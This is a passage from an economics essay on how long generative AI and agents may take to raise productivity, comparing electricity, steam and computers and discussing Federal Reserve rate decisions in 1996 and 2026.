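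Prices may not keep falling this fast for every user. Memory chips have become more expensive as data centres compete for them, and the newest systems do far more computing for each request. Soto and colleagues also warn that a model's posted price can be misleading, because a better model may cost more per word but less for the whole task.

The most original argument for a short lag is that software agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, can do some of the work needed to adopt AI. Paul David thought factories were slow to electrify partly because too few engineers and architects knew how to redesign them, and electric motors could not help with that. In an office, an agent can rewrite an old stock-control program, move records to a new system or prepare training material for staff. By late 2026 agents could often finish software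 tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Soto and colleagues report that the length of task agents could manage had been doubling every several months.

This would shorten the technical part of a reorganisation more than the rest. An agent can connect the sales database to the warehouse, but it can't decide which department will lose its budget or persuade a manager to accept the change. In the software example, an agent that reviews code would help with the queue only if the company were willing to release changes that no person had read. In late 2026, agents that could do a large share of such work were less than two years old, so economists had little evidence about how much time they save across a whole firm.

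AI might also speed up research. Baily and colleagues call a tool that does this an "invention in the method of invention" and compare it with the microscope, which helped scientists make many discoveries. Carollo and colleagues mention an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and the use of AI in protein research. A discovery can take many years to become a product, so faster research would do more to prolong productivity growth than to bring it forward.

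Brynjolfsson is the best-known economist who expects large effects soon. In Wells (2026), *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, he speaks of "the potential to have massive productivity gains", though the surveys of executives do not yet show such gains. His view carries some weight because he spent years explaining why the gains from computers came late, and he now believes firms have already made much of the early investment in AI.

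### The case for a longer lag

Somebody usually has to check what AI produces. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. AI drafts it almost instantly, checking the draft takes 20 minutes, and a quarter of the drafts are so poor that the worker has to start again. The average time per task is

20 + 0.25 × 60 = 35 minutes

which saves 42 per cent. If the errors are harder to find and checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 50 + 15 = 65 minutes and the worker would be quicker without AI. The benefit therefore depends on how easily people can spot mistakes as well as on how often AI makes them. A programmer can run a test. A lawyer may have to read every case that the draft cites.

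More reliable models make fewer errors, but people may not check their output much less until someone can prove that the models are reliable. A doctor or lawyer is still legally responsible for a mistake that could injure a patient or lose a court case, and so has reason to read everything. Hospitals, insurers and regulators can change these rules, but they usually want evidence from years of use. In case studies of four industries, Baily and colleagues listed regulation, skill shortages and high adoption costs among the barriers to using AI, and found that some attempts had been disappointing so far.

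Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on such limits. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, first using those products and spreading them through the economy. AI research can speed up invention without speeding up the later stages, which depend on people, organisations and laws. They also argue that tests of AI models are weak evidence of how useful the models are at work, because a lawyer's job, for example, does not consist of answering bar exam questions. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

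Narayanan and Kapoor's argument was stronger in early 2025, when most people used AI through a chatbot that answered one question at a time. Agents now complete many real tasks, at least in software. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang's results fit the argument quite well, because the gains shrank at each step from the programmer to the customer.

Training and redesign take time too. A bank that uses AI to fill in its existing loan forms faster saves some staff time. To save much more, it might have to abolish most of the forms, which would mean changing what it asks customers, how it stores the answers and how it explains to regulators why it refused a loan. The need for this kind of complementary investment slowed the gains from electricity and computers.

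Rapid improvement in AI may delay firms' efforts to redesign their work around it. Mary Daly suggested in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *The AI Moment?* (2026) that firms may be busy buying and learning new tools, such as agents, instead of rethinking their business. A firm that spends a year redesigning its work around one generation of AI may find that the next generation needs a different design. It is then reasonable for each firm to wait, but waiting delays the gains to the economy as a whole.

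People can use generative AI with little equipment, but the companies that supply it need a great deal. According to JRJ's summary of the Federal Reserve paper, the delivery time for some gas turbines, which can power data centres, has risen from two years to more than five. Shortages of electricity and chips could keep prices high just as firms try to use AI more intensively.

Some economists doubt the size of the gains more than their timing. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, estimated AI's effect over ten years by multiplying the share of work it would take over by the saving in cost. He took estimates that AI could affect about 19.9 per cent of work, weighted by its economic value, and assumed that using it would pay in 23 per cent of those cases within ten years:

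19.9% × 23% = 4.6% of work

With an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent, total factor productivity would rise by

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

over the whole decade, which nobody would notice in the annual figures.

Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that using AI would be profitable in only 23 per cent of the affected work. That figure came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a custom system. Generative AI is cheaper to adapt. If using AI were profitable in all of the affected work, the gain would be 2.9 per cent. If the cost saving also doubled, the gain would be 5.7 per cent, or more than half a percentage point a year. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster research. It is a poor guide to what agents might do by 2034, though a good one to what the chatbots of 2023 could do for existing tasks.

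Frey also expects AI to add less to productivity growth than computers did. If he is right that computers gave a one-off gain by replacing slow ways of handling information, fast adoption of AI could raise growth after a short lag but still have a small total effect, because the boost would end once most offices had switched.

So far, the evidence suggests that generative AI is being adopted faster than earlier technologies, but not that gains follow adoption any sooner. AI agents are the main reason to think that the wait for gains will shrink. A useful sign would be growth in software releases catching up with growth in coding, since software firms have had the tools longest and understand them best.

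### The four explanations of 2017

AI's effect on productivity puzzled economists even before ChatGPT. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* in 2017, computers had become very good at recognising images and speech. On one standard test, the share of photographs that the best programs mislabelled had fallen from over 30 per cent in 2010 to less than 5 per cent in 2016. Yet productivity had been growing slowly for more than a decade. Their paper considered four explanations for this mismatch.

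| Explanation | What it claimed | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False hopes | AI would never be as useful as its supporters expected | Wrong about what AI can do; open on what it is worth |
| Mismeasurement | The gains existed but statistics missed them | Weak for the slowdown after 2004; possible on a small scale now |
| Redistribution | A few firms gained at the expense of others | Some supporting signs, none of them conclusive |
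| Lags | The gains would come after firms had reorganised | Growth did recover, but largely before firms used AI |

The technology has advanced much further than people who suspected that hopes for it were false would have predicted. Some hopes did fail, or at least were delayed, including one for driverless vehicles that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used as an example. If these vehicles reduced the number of professional drivers in the United States from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, the country could produce the same output with 120 million private-sector workers instead of 122 million. Labour productivity would rise by 1.7 per cent, or 0.17 per cent a year over ten years. They did not predict a date for this, but nine years later nothing close to it had happened.

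Research at the time showed that mismeasurement did not explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. It may matter a little more now. According to JRJ's summary, about half of American adults used AI outside work in 2025, mostly to find information and to write, and many paid nothing for it. National accounts leave out most of that benefit. They may also miss the training and redesign that firms are paying for, which is the kind of omission that produces the productivity J-curve. Syverson thinks it is too early to tell where AI is on that curve.

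Redistribution is difficult to test. In the second quarter of 2026, workers received 52.9 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This is consistent with large profits at a few successful firms, but the share had been falling long before AI could have affected it. Large companies adopt AI more often than small ones, so their lead may grow.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson favoured lags as the explanation for slow productivity growth. They argued that a decade of slow growth was no reason to expect another, because past productivity growth had been almost useless for predicting the next ten years. They were right that growth would recover, but their explanation still needs evidence. The findings of Carollo and colleagues suggest that the recovery began too early for generative AI to have caused it, and that too few firms were using older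 kinds of AI in 2022 for them to explain much of it.

### Four possible starting dates

The length of AI's lag depends even more than electricity's on the choice of starting date. Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, compares the histories of the two technologies and dates AI from the 1950s, when researchers named the field. In her account, commercial products and wide adoption must come before any steady rise in productivity growth. The table adds three later dates and pairs each with a rough equivalent in the history of electricity.

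| Start of AI | Years to the end of 2026 | Rough equivalent for electricity | Years to the surge of 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956: researchers meet at Dartmouth College to study "artificial intelligence" | 70 | 1831: Faraday generates a current | 89 |
| 2012: a neural network wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 | 1871: Zénobe Gramme demonstrates a practical dynamo | 49 |
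| 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 4 | 1881: first central power stations | 39 |
| 2025: companies begin to sell capable software agents widely | 1 | 1885: Sprague's larger motors | 35 |

Firms had little AI to buy for most of the seventy years since 1956, so counting from that year makes AI look like one of the slowest technologies in history to spread. Counting from 1956 also treats very different methods as one technology. The AI programs of the 1950s to the 1980s mostly followed rules that people had written, while today's models learn from large amounts of data.

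The year 2012 is a better starting point for AI in general. It suits the factories that McElheran and her co-authors studied, some of which bought machine-learning software within five years and waited several more for a gain. Counting from 2012 would also make the faster growth since 2022 look like a ten-year lag, close to the eight to twelve years that Goldman Sachs estimated for computers. The earlier objection still applies, though, since fewer than one firm in twenty-five reported using AI as late as September 2023.

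The fairest starting date for generative AI is 2022, when the general public could first use it easily, just as manufacturers could first buy power from a central station in the 1880s. By that measure it is four years old. At the same age, electric light and power had reached hardly any homes or factories, and the personal computer was on a minority of desks. If agents turn out to make firms reorganise, later historians may prefer 2025 as the starting date, and almost all the productivity figures published so far would then describe the years before the technology arrived.

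## Setting interest rates before the productivity shows: the Federal Reserve in 1996 and 2026

A central bank has to set interest rates before it knows whether a new technology has raised productivity, because its decisions take a year or more to have most of their effect. It has to estimate potential output, the most the economy can produce without pushing inflation up, before reliable figures exist. The Federal Reserve faced this problem in 1996, when the new technology was computers. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, correctly believed that productivity was growing faster than official figures showed, and the bank left interest rates alone. In 2026 the Federal Reserve faces a similar judgement about AI, and so far it has raised rates.

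### Two readings of 4 per cent growth

Suppose an economy produces its potential output in year 0, with inflation at 2 per cent, and output then grows by 4 per cent a year. At the end of year 1, the central bank has to choose an interest rate that will mostly affect spending in year 2. Statisticians can measure output, but nobody can observe potential output, which may still be growing by 2 per cent a year or may now be growing by 5 per cent because of a new technology.

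| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 104 | 108.2 |
| Potential output if it grows 2% a year | 100 | 102 | 104.0 |
| Gap between output and that potential | 0 | +2.0% | +4.0% |
| Potential output if it grows 5% a year | 100 | 105 | 110.3 |
| Gap between output and that potential | 0 | −1.0% | −1.9% |

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule for setting interest rates that many economists still use as a benchmark. Besides responding to inflation, the rule raises the rate by half a percentage point for each 1 per cent that output is above potential, and lowers it by the same amount for each 1 per cent below. For the year 2 forecast, the rule gives a rate 2 points above normal if potential output is growing slowly, and about 1 point below normal if it is growing fast.

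Inflation would eventually show whether the economy was overheating, but probably too late. If inflation rises by 0.2 points when output stays 1 per cent above potential for a year, then after the first year it would be about 2.2 per cent in the overheating economy and 1.9 per cent in the other. A change in petrol prices could easily hide that difference. Productivity figures might not help either, since an ordinary boom can also raise output per hour for a while.

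A central bank that waits for clear evidence of higher productivity therefore takes longer to recognise what policy the economy needs. The productivity lag adds to the inside lag, and the bank still has to wait for its decision to take effect.

### Greenspan's case for waiting

In September 1996 unemployment was 5.2 per cent, lower than many economists thought the country could sustain. Daly, then starting her career at the San Francisco Fed, recalls that officials were worried about inflation and that the standard models pointed to higher interest rates. A week before the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee met on 24 September, Reuters reported that eight of the twelve regional Reserve Banks had asked to raise the rate at which they lend to commercial banks.

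Greenspan doubted the official productivity figures, which showed little gain from firms' heavy spending on computers. In his memoir *The Age of Turbulence* (2007), he describes asking his staff to break the figures down by industry. Output per hour in services appeared to be falling, which was hard to believe of businesses that faced strong competition and were buying new equipment.

Profits gave him another reason for doubt. The cost of labour in each unit of output rises by roughly the growth in hourly pay minus the growth in productivity. Suppose that pay rises by 3.5 per cent a year, prices by 2 per cent and official productivity by 1 per cent. Labour costs per unit then rise by 2.5 per cent, faster than prices, so profit margins should shrink. If margins are growing instead, and other costs have not fallen relative to prices, labour costs per unit must be rising by less than 2 per cent:

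3.5% − productivity growth < 2%, so productivity growth > 1.5%

Greenspan also collected evidence from companies. By Daly's account, wholesalers and retailers were using computers to track their stock and keep less of it in warehouses. Trucking companies used satellite positioning to make fewer empty trips. Manufacturers designed products on computers, which let them customise goods in large numbers and waste less material. Daly's colleagues visited factories where managers were asking how to redesign the whole production process around computers. That looked to her like the stage at which electric power had begun to raise productivity.

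The committee kept its interest rate at 5.25 per cent in September, and over the next two years it raised the rate only once, by a quarter of a point in March 1997. Output grew by more than 4 per cent a year from 1997 to 1999. Unemployment fell to about 4 per cent by 2000, yet consumer prices rose by less than 2 per cent in both 1997 and 1998.

Richard Anderson and Kevin Kliesen pointed out in a 2006 study, which Daly cites, that the productivity data published in 1995 and 1996 showed no sign of faster growth, while the revised data show that productivity had begun to accelerate before 1995. Greenspan was therefore mostly detecting a gain that had already happened, which is easier than predicting one. This makes 1996 a weaker precedent for cutting rates in the expectation of future gains from AI.

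### Other causes of low inflation, and the crash of 2000

Inflation stayed low for reasons besides computers. Daly cites reviews of the decade by Jeffrey Frankel and Peter Orszag and by Gregory Mankiw, who also point to deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices. Some of these changes could also have raised profit margins by making materials cheaper, so Greenspan's reasoning from profits was suggestive but not conclusive. If oil prices had doubled in 1997, inflation might well have risen and the same decision might have looked reckless, even with the same productivity growth.

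Waiting to raise rates further was also less risky than it sounds, because borrowing was already fairly expensive. Consumer prices had risen by about 3 per cent in the year to September 1996, so the committee's interest rate of 5.25 per cent was more than 2 points above inflation.

Daly argues that Greenspan's success came from good practice as well as good luck. Greenspan did look for contradictions in the data and try to resolve them, instead of trusting a hunch. But a single success cannot show how often the method works. Executives tend to describe new technology favourably during any boom, so a chairman who is already convinced of its benefits will find supporting examples.

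Greenspan's correct judgement about productivity did not prevent a crash in share prices either. At the September 1996 meeting, he acknowledged that the stock market had a bubble problem. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, kept rising until March 2000 and then lost 78 per cent of its value by October 2002. A recession began in March 2001. In Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, treats this as a warning that investors can expect too much of a technology even when it does raise productivity.

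Higher rates in 1996 might not have prevented the crash. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by 1.75 percentage points between June 1999 and May 2000, and the Nasdaq still nearly doubled before its peak. A rate increase large enough to stop the speculation might also have stopped much of the useful investment.

### The opposite mistake in the 1970s

Officials in the 1970s made the opposite error. American productivity growth fell by about half after 1973, and they were slow to realise that the slowdown would last. Athanasios Orphanides, an economist who worked at the Federal Reserve, reconstructed the officials' estimates of potential output and argued in *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003) that they were much too high. Officials thought the economy had a lot of spare capacity, so they kept interest rates too low and inflation rose.

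A small error in the growth rate of potential output soon becomes a large error in its level. If officials expect output per hour to grow by 3 per cent a year and it grows by only 1.5 per cent, after four years they will overestimate potential output by about 6 per cent. Taylor's rule would then set the interest rate 3 percentage points too low. Orphanides found that the rule would not have prevented the inflation of the 1970s if officials had applied it to the figures they had at the time.

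This cannot be the whole explanation for the inflation. The jump in oil prices also contributed, and President Richard Nixon had pressed the Federal Reserve for easier policy. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler found in 2000 that before 1979 the Fed typically raised its interest rate by less than the rise in inflation. By this measure, officials reacted too weakly to inflation, which they could see even if they misjudged potential output.

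The 1970s matter to anyone drawing a lesson from 1996, because a Federal Reserve chairman who assumed in 1975 that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed would have made inflation worse. Officials who expected the old productivity trend to continue overestimated productivity growth in the 1970s and underestimated it in the 1990s.

One response is to rely less on estimates of potential output. In 2002 Orphanides and John Williams, who now runs the New York Fed, proposed rules that set interest rates based on changes in unemployment rather than its distance from an estimated normal level. The central bank then does not have to know what level is normal. The drawback is that it may react too little when unemployment is very high but steady.

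### How AI could change the lags

Lenzu argues that AI complicates Friedman's long and variable lags, partly because it may shorten some lags and lengthen others. A retailer whose software resets prices every day can pass on a change in costs sooner than one that prints a yearly catalogue, and better information may lead people to react sooner to news from the central bank. But firms need time to reorganise around AI, and their costs may rise before they fall. Prices could then respond to a central bank's decisions faster than they used to, while the economy's capacity takes years to respond to AI.

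The second is the problem in the 4 per cent example. When a technology is spreading quickly, it may take economists years to tell whether output is rising because of excess demand or higher potential output.

Lenzu's second point is the stronger one, because what it describes happened in both the 1970s and the 1990s. The claim that AI will change how fast monetary policy works is mostly theoretical so far, and even in theory it is often unclear whether AI would speed it up or slow it down. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) gives the example of inventories. Better forecasts may help a firm meet a surge in demand from stock without paying for overtime. But if the firm uses those forecasts to keep less stock, the same surge may push its costs up faster.

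He also notes that faster growth can weaken the optimistic case for lower rates by raising the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps output at potential. Firms want to borrow more to invest, while people who expect higher incomes have less reason to save. In the 4 per cent example, the fast-growing economy seemed to need a cut of about 1 point, which a 1-point rise in the natural rate would cancel. The natural rate would rise only temporarily if AI raised output once and growth then returned to its old rate, but it would stay higher if AI raised growth permanently.

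The most enthusiastic forecasts for AI are therefore a poor argument for permanently low interest rates, although a burst of productivity growth could still justify a temporary cut by lowering inflation.

### Why AI can raise prices first

Whether AI raises or lowers inflation depends on how its effect on productivity compares with its effect on firms' costs. Lenzu starts from a standard model of how firms set prices, which in simplified form is

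inflation = λ × (cost pressure − productivity) + β × expected inflation

Cost pressure covers wages, materials and other inputs. Cost pressure and productivity are both percentage gaps from their normal levels. The number λ measures how strongly firms pass higher costs on to customers, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the inflation they expect.

Suppose that λ is 0.1 for each quarter and that expected inflation does not change. While firms are adopting AI, their input costs are 3 per cent above normal, but reorganisation has pushed their productivity 1 per cent below normal, as in the early part of a productivity J-curve. That adds

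0.1 × (3 − (−1)) = 0.4 percentage points

to inflation in the quarter. A few years later, cost pressure has eased to 1 per cent and productivity is 4 per cent above normal:

0.1 × (1 − 4) = −0.3 percentage points

The same technology first raises inflation and then lowers it. The real numbers could be much smaller or larger, and nobody knows how many years separate the two stages.

The first stage was visible by 2026. According to Lenzu, the main AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to investment in 2025. They compete with other buyers for memory chips, electricity and skilled labour. In the minutes of its July 2026 meeting, the Federal Reserve reported large price rises for chips and steel, and notable wage increases for electricians, machinists and engineers. Some officials also saw pressure on the prices of smartphones, computer equipment, software and electricity.

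Expectations of higher productivity can raise demand before productivity itself rises. If investors believe that AI will make companies more profitable, share prices rise, and shareholders spend some of their new wealth. Some officials noted in July that stock market gains were supporting spending, particularly by richer households.

Officials disagreed about how widely AI had raised consumer prices. Several thought it had done so only in a few categories. Several others thought it was already raising prices more broadly by increasing total demand, or soon would. The difference affects whether a rate rise makes sense. If electronics and electricity make up 5 per cent of household spending and become 10 per cent more expensive in one year, they add half a percentage point to inflation that year, and nothing the next if their prices then stay the same. A rate rise would have much of its effect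 after the problem had passed. It makes more sense if total demand is too high, because prices will keep rising across the economy until demand slows or capacity catches up.

Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman since May, presented price data for 199 categories of consumer spending at the bank's summer conference in Jackson Hole (Warsh 2026, *In Our Time*). Over the previous year, 54 per cent of goods and services had risen in price by more than 3 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the two decades before the pandemic. Inflation was clearly broad, but that does not show that AI caused it, because tariffs and a conflict in the Middle East were raising costs at the same time.

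### Warsh and the decisions of 2026

Before he took office, Warsh argued that AI would let the economy grow faster without more inflation. According to Quartz, he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" in 2025. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said such gains should allow the Federal Reserve to cut rates, which Trump wanted. Others doubted the timing. Robert Kaplan, a former president of the Dallas Fed, thought Warsh might not be able to make that case to his colleagues until late 2026 or 2027. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, expected AI to have no visible effect on inflation until after Trump left the White House.

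Warsh left rates unchanged at his first meeting in June and announced a task force on productivity and jobs. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the task force's leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. They know AI well, but all three have ties to companies that build or invest in it, so they may not be the most sceptical judges of when it will raise productivity.

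Warsh kept his optimism separate from his decisions. In July he told Congress that AI was "perhaps the most significant change in our economy in my adult lifetime", FedScoop reported. At Jackson Hole in August he left open whether and when AI would cause a sustained rise in productivity. He said the Federal Reserve observes activity directly but can only infer supply, and that the task force's advice would not affect current decisions. Inflation was 3.7 per cent against a target of 2 per cent, so he wanted the Federal Reserve to concentrate on prices.

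Three members of the committee had already voted in July to raise rates. In September the whole committee agreed to the first rise in three years (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). It took the target range to 3.75–4.00 per cent. In October the committee voted ten to two to leave the range there (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). That decision was "a close call", according to the minutes (quoted in Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*).

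One of the two dissenters, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, had said in a July 2025 speech, *AI: A Fed Policymaker's View*, that AI could lower inflation over time but might raise prices in the meantime by causing a surge in investment. She expects AI to raise productivity, so her dissent shows that an official can believe in the long-run gains and still vote for higher rates now. The columnist Jonathan Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, similarly describes chairman Warsh's theory as a long-run bet at a time when AI is adding to inflation.

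Daly draws three lessons from 1996 for officials who have to make this judgement:

- national averages will not contain all the answers, so officials should study individual industries and firms;
- no fixed list of data will do, and they should look for figures that contradict each other and find out why;
- they should talk to businesses, which experiment with a technology long before it affects national productivity.

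These offer a way to compare 2026 with 1996, though she does not claim that they amount to a plan for AI. The comparison favours higher rates. Greenspan heard about gains from many companies, but most executives in the large survey published in 2026 said AI had not yet affected their firms' productivity.

His reasoning from profits does not show hidden productivity growth now either. Warsh reported that the profits of large listed companies had grown more than 20 per cent in a year, with margins well above their usual level. But in the year to June, hourly pay rose 3.5 per cent and consumer prices rose about 3.7 per cent. Because prices rose faster than pay, margins could have grown even if productivity had not. In the 1996 example, prices rose more slowly than pay, so only higher productivity or lower costs elsewhere could explain the profits.

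Even after the September rise, the policy rate in 2026 was only about 0.2 percentage points above the inflation rate that Warsh had quoted in August, compared with more than 2 points in 1996. Waiting to raise rates in 2026 would have left borrowing cheap while inflation was well above target.

### Unemployment and the next decision

AI may also make unemployment harder to interpret. On 16 November Warsh described three scenarios (Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). In the best one, AI raises growth and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth is high but AI displaces workers faster than they can find other jobs. In the third, AI earns less than investors hoped, share prices fall and the economy slows.

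Unemployment rises in both bad scenarios, but they need different policies. A rate cut can help if people lose their jobs because spending has collapsed. If they lose their jobs because AI does the work and they lack the skills for the remaining vacancies, a cut may mostly add to inflation. Cook said in 2025 that dealing with this second kind of disruption was very important but outside the scope of monetary policy. Early on, officials may not know which kind of unemployment they are seeing.

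*Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) noted that Warsh did not mention inflation in the November speech, although many of his colleagues blamed data centres for rising prices. The minutes of the October meeting came out two days after the speech. *Fed minutes* (Rugaber, 2026) reported that nearly all officials expected to raise the rate by another quarter point in December. A large majority worried that inflation could persist even if the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded.

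An interest-rate rise in December 2026 could have its largest effect on prices at any time from late 2027 to mid-2031, based on published American estimates. AI might be lowering firms' costs by then, in which case the rise would turn out to have been unnecessary. The Federal Reserve could respond by cutting rates, but the cuts would also take time to work. If it delayed the rise and the gains from AI came late, it would have to bring down inflation that had lasted even longer. Some of the officials who wanted a rise in July argued that acting early would help avoid a steeper and more costly series of rises later.

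## Does Friedman's reasoning hold for technologies?

Friedman's case against timing policy to the business cycle rests on three claims:

- the effects of a decision arrive late;
- nobody can predict how late;
- officials cannot undo the decision in time if the economy's needs change.

If all three are true, a policy meant to steady the economy will often push it the wrong way. Technologies also take effect after long delays that are hard to predict. But people don't build technologies such as the steam engine to end recessions, so a late technology does not do the kind of harm Friedman feared. His reasoning applies better to governments and central banks that have to respond to a technology before they can see what it does.

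### Steam's eighty-year lag

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam then added to British output per worker, both by giving each worker more power and by making power cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, stationary engines (those in mines and factories) earned about 2.2 per cent of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year:

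2.2% × 3.9% = 0.09 percentage points a year

In 1900 prices, a year's use of one steam horsepower cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. The saving on 9.66 million horsepower was £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Spread over forty years, that saving added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth, bringing steam's total contribution to 0.14 points a year. Crafts made similar estimates for railways, which at first ran entirely on steam.

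| Points added per year to growth in British output per worker | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity growth for sixty years after Watt's patent. Crafts put the lag at about 80 years, twice as long as the lag for electricity. The journal version of his paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts the peak effect about a hundred years after the invention.

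Even at its peak, steam added only 0.38 points a year. By the same method, computers, software and communications equipment added 0.68 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990, when economists were wondering why computers did so little. Crafts suggests the real paradox may be that people expected so much of them. American statistics adjust prices for computing power, which makes computers look better in this comparison, but Crafts roughly estimates that this accounts for less than 0.2 points.

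These figures leave out gains that steam made possible elsewhere, such as larger factories in towns. Crafts thinks most of those came after 1850, so including them would make steam's effect look even later.

### Predicting the delay

The three fairly well-documented productivity lags are about 80 years for steam, 39 for electricity (counted from the first power stations) and 24 for computers (counted from the first microprocessor). The lags seem to be getting shorter, although the lag for computers was almost as long as electricity's if it is counted from the first integrated circuits.

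Three cases are also too few to show how much lags vary. The three lags have a standard deviation of 29 years. Even if they were independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 15 to 180 years. Friedman and Schwartz had 42 turning points and still could not explain the variation they found.

There is much more data on adoption. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The working-paper version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gives an average of 47 years and more detail.

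Comin and Hobijn inferred each adoption date from the way use of the technology grew. Growth is usually steep at first and then slows, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably started recently. For steamships and motor ships, this method gave 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. For almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, it gave a date more than ten years before the technology was invented, and they dropped those results.

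The remaining lags had a standard deviation of 39 years. The technology and the country together account for 83 per cent of the variation, but this doesn't make adoption predictable in advance, because nobody knows a technology's typical lag until it has spread through many countries. At the start, a forecaster knows mainly when the technology appeared, which helps only somewhat. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster if it appeared a decade later.

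Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average adoption lag of 41 years. The year of invention accounted for a little under half of the variation in the logarithm of the lag. Technologies that appeared in the same year could take very different times to spread:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
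|---|---|---|
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |

A careful forecaster might have guessed that electric cars would take longer than personal computers, because they needed better batteries and had to compete with petrol cars. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the UN agency where Fink and his colleagues work, attributes such differences to factors including the cost of equipment, infrastructure and regulation. Knowing these factors helps to rank technologies by speed, but nobody in 1973 could have used them to predict 37 years rather than 20 or 60. Adoption lags are therefore variable in roughly Friedman's sense.

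The choice of starting dates also exaggerates how much faster the newest technologies spread. Fink and colleagues measured solar power's lag from a laboratory cell, but measured that of fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks from their commercial launch in 2009, so 4G's average lag of two years excludes its development. But lags also fell among technologies invented before 1990, so the choice of dates does not explain all of the speed-up.

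### Adoption without much productivity

A technology can reach a country long before it makes much difference there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) uses data on 25 technologies over two centuries to separate when a technology arrived from how intensively people then used it. Poorer countries narrowed the gap in arrival dates, but the gap in intensity widened. On average, countries outside the rich Western group used a technology only 47 per cent as intensively as that group.

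In their model, these two trends made the income gap between Western and other countries 2.9 times as wide between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 times in reality. The gap widened even though adoption lags shortened, so shorter lags are weak evidence that productivity gains will also come sooner.

Fink and colleagues found that poorer countries are catching up in their use of mobile networks, after falling behind with older technologies. But their data for these networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, so someone in range who cannot afford a phone counts the same as someone who runs a business on one.

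WIPO reports that generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release, while the telegraph and the car took about four decades to spread around the world. By that measure, generative AI's adoption lag is practically zero, but four years later its effect on productivity is still hard to find.

### A permanent change with no wrong moment

A technology is even harder to reverse than a change in interest rates. A central bank can undo a rate rise at its next meeting, although the effects of the rise will continue for a while. A factory owner can scrap a steam engine, but people will still know how to build one.

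A long lag does much less harm with technologies than in monetary policy. A late policy can easily fail Friedman's 1953 test, because an economy that needs stimulus now may need restraint in two years. Britain, by contrast, had as much use for cheap power in 1850 as in 1769. It missed eighty years of possible gains, but the gains were still welcome when they came.

Not everyone welcomes the effects of a new technology. A weaver who loses her job to a machine is worse off if it happens in a recession. But her problem is when help arrives, which a government can influence.

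Economists can also study interest-rate changes much more easily than major technologies. Central banks have changed rates many times, so researchers can average over episodes and check whether the pattern holds. Each major technology arrives only once, in an economy that has changed since the previous one arrived.

The effect of a technology, unlike that of a past interest rate rise, can grow because engineers keep improving it, as they did with the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's older engine burned about 30 pounds of coal for work that took Watt's engine 12.5. High-pressure engines cut that to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. These engines needed stronger boilers, and they were not worth buying for textile mills until a new boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

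Much of what Britain gained after 1850 therefore came from engines that Watt could not have built. Railways, a new use of steam, raised productivity fairly quickly. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and over the next twenty years railways added 0.16 percentage points to annual growth. The lag is less than twenty years if it is counted from the opening of that line instead of from Watt's patent.

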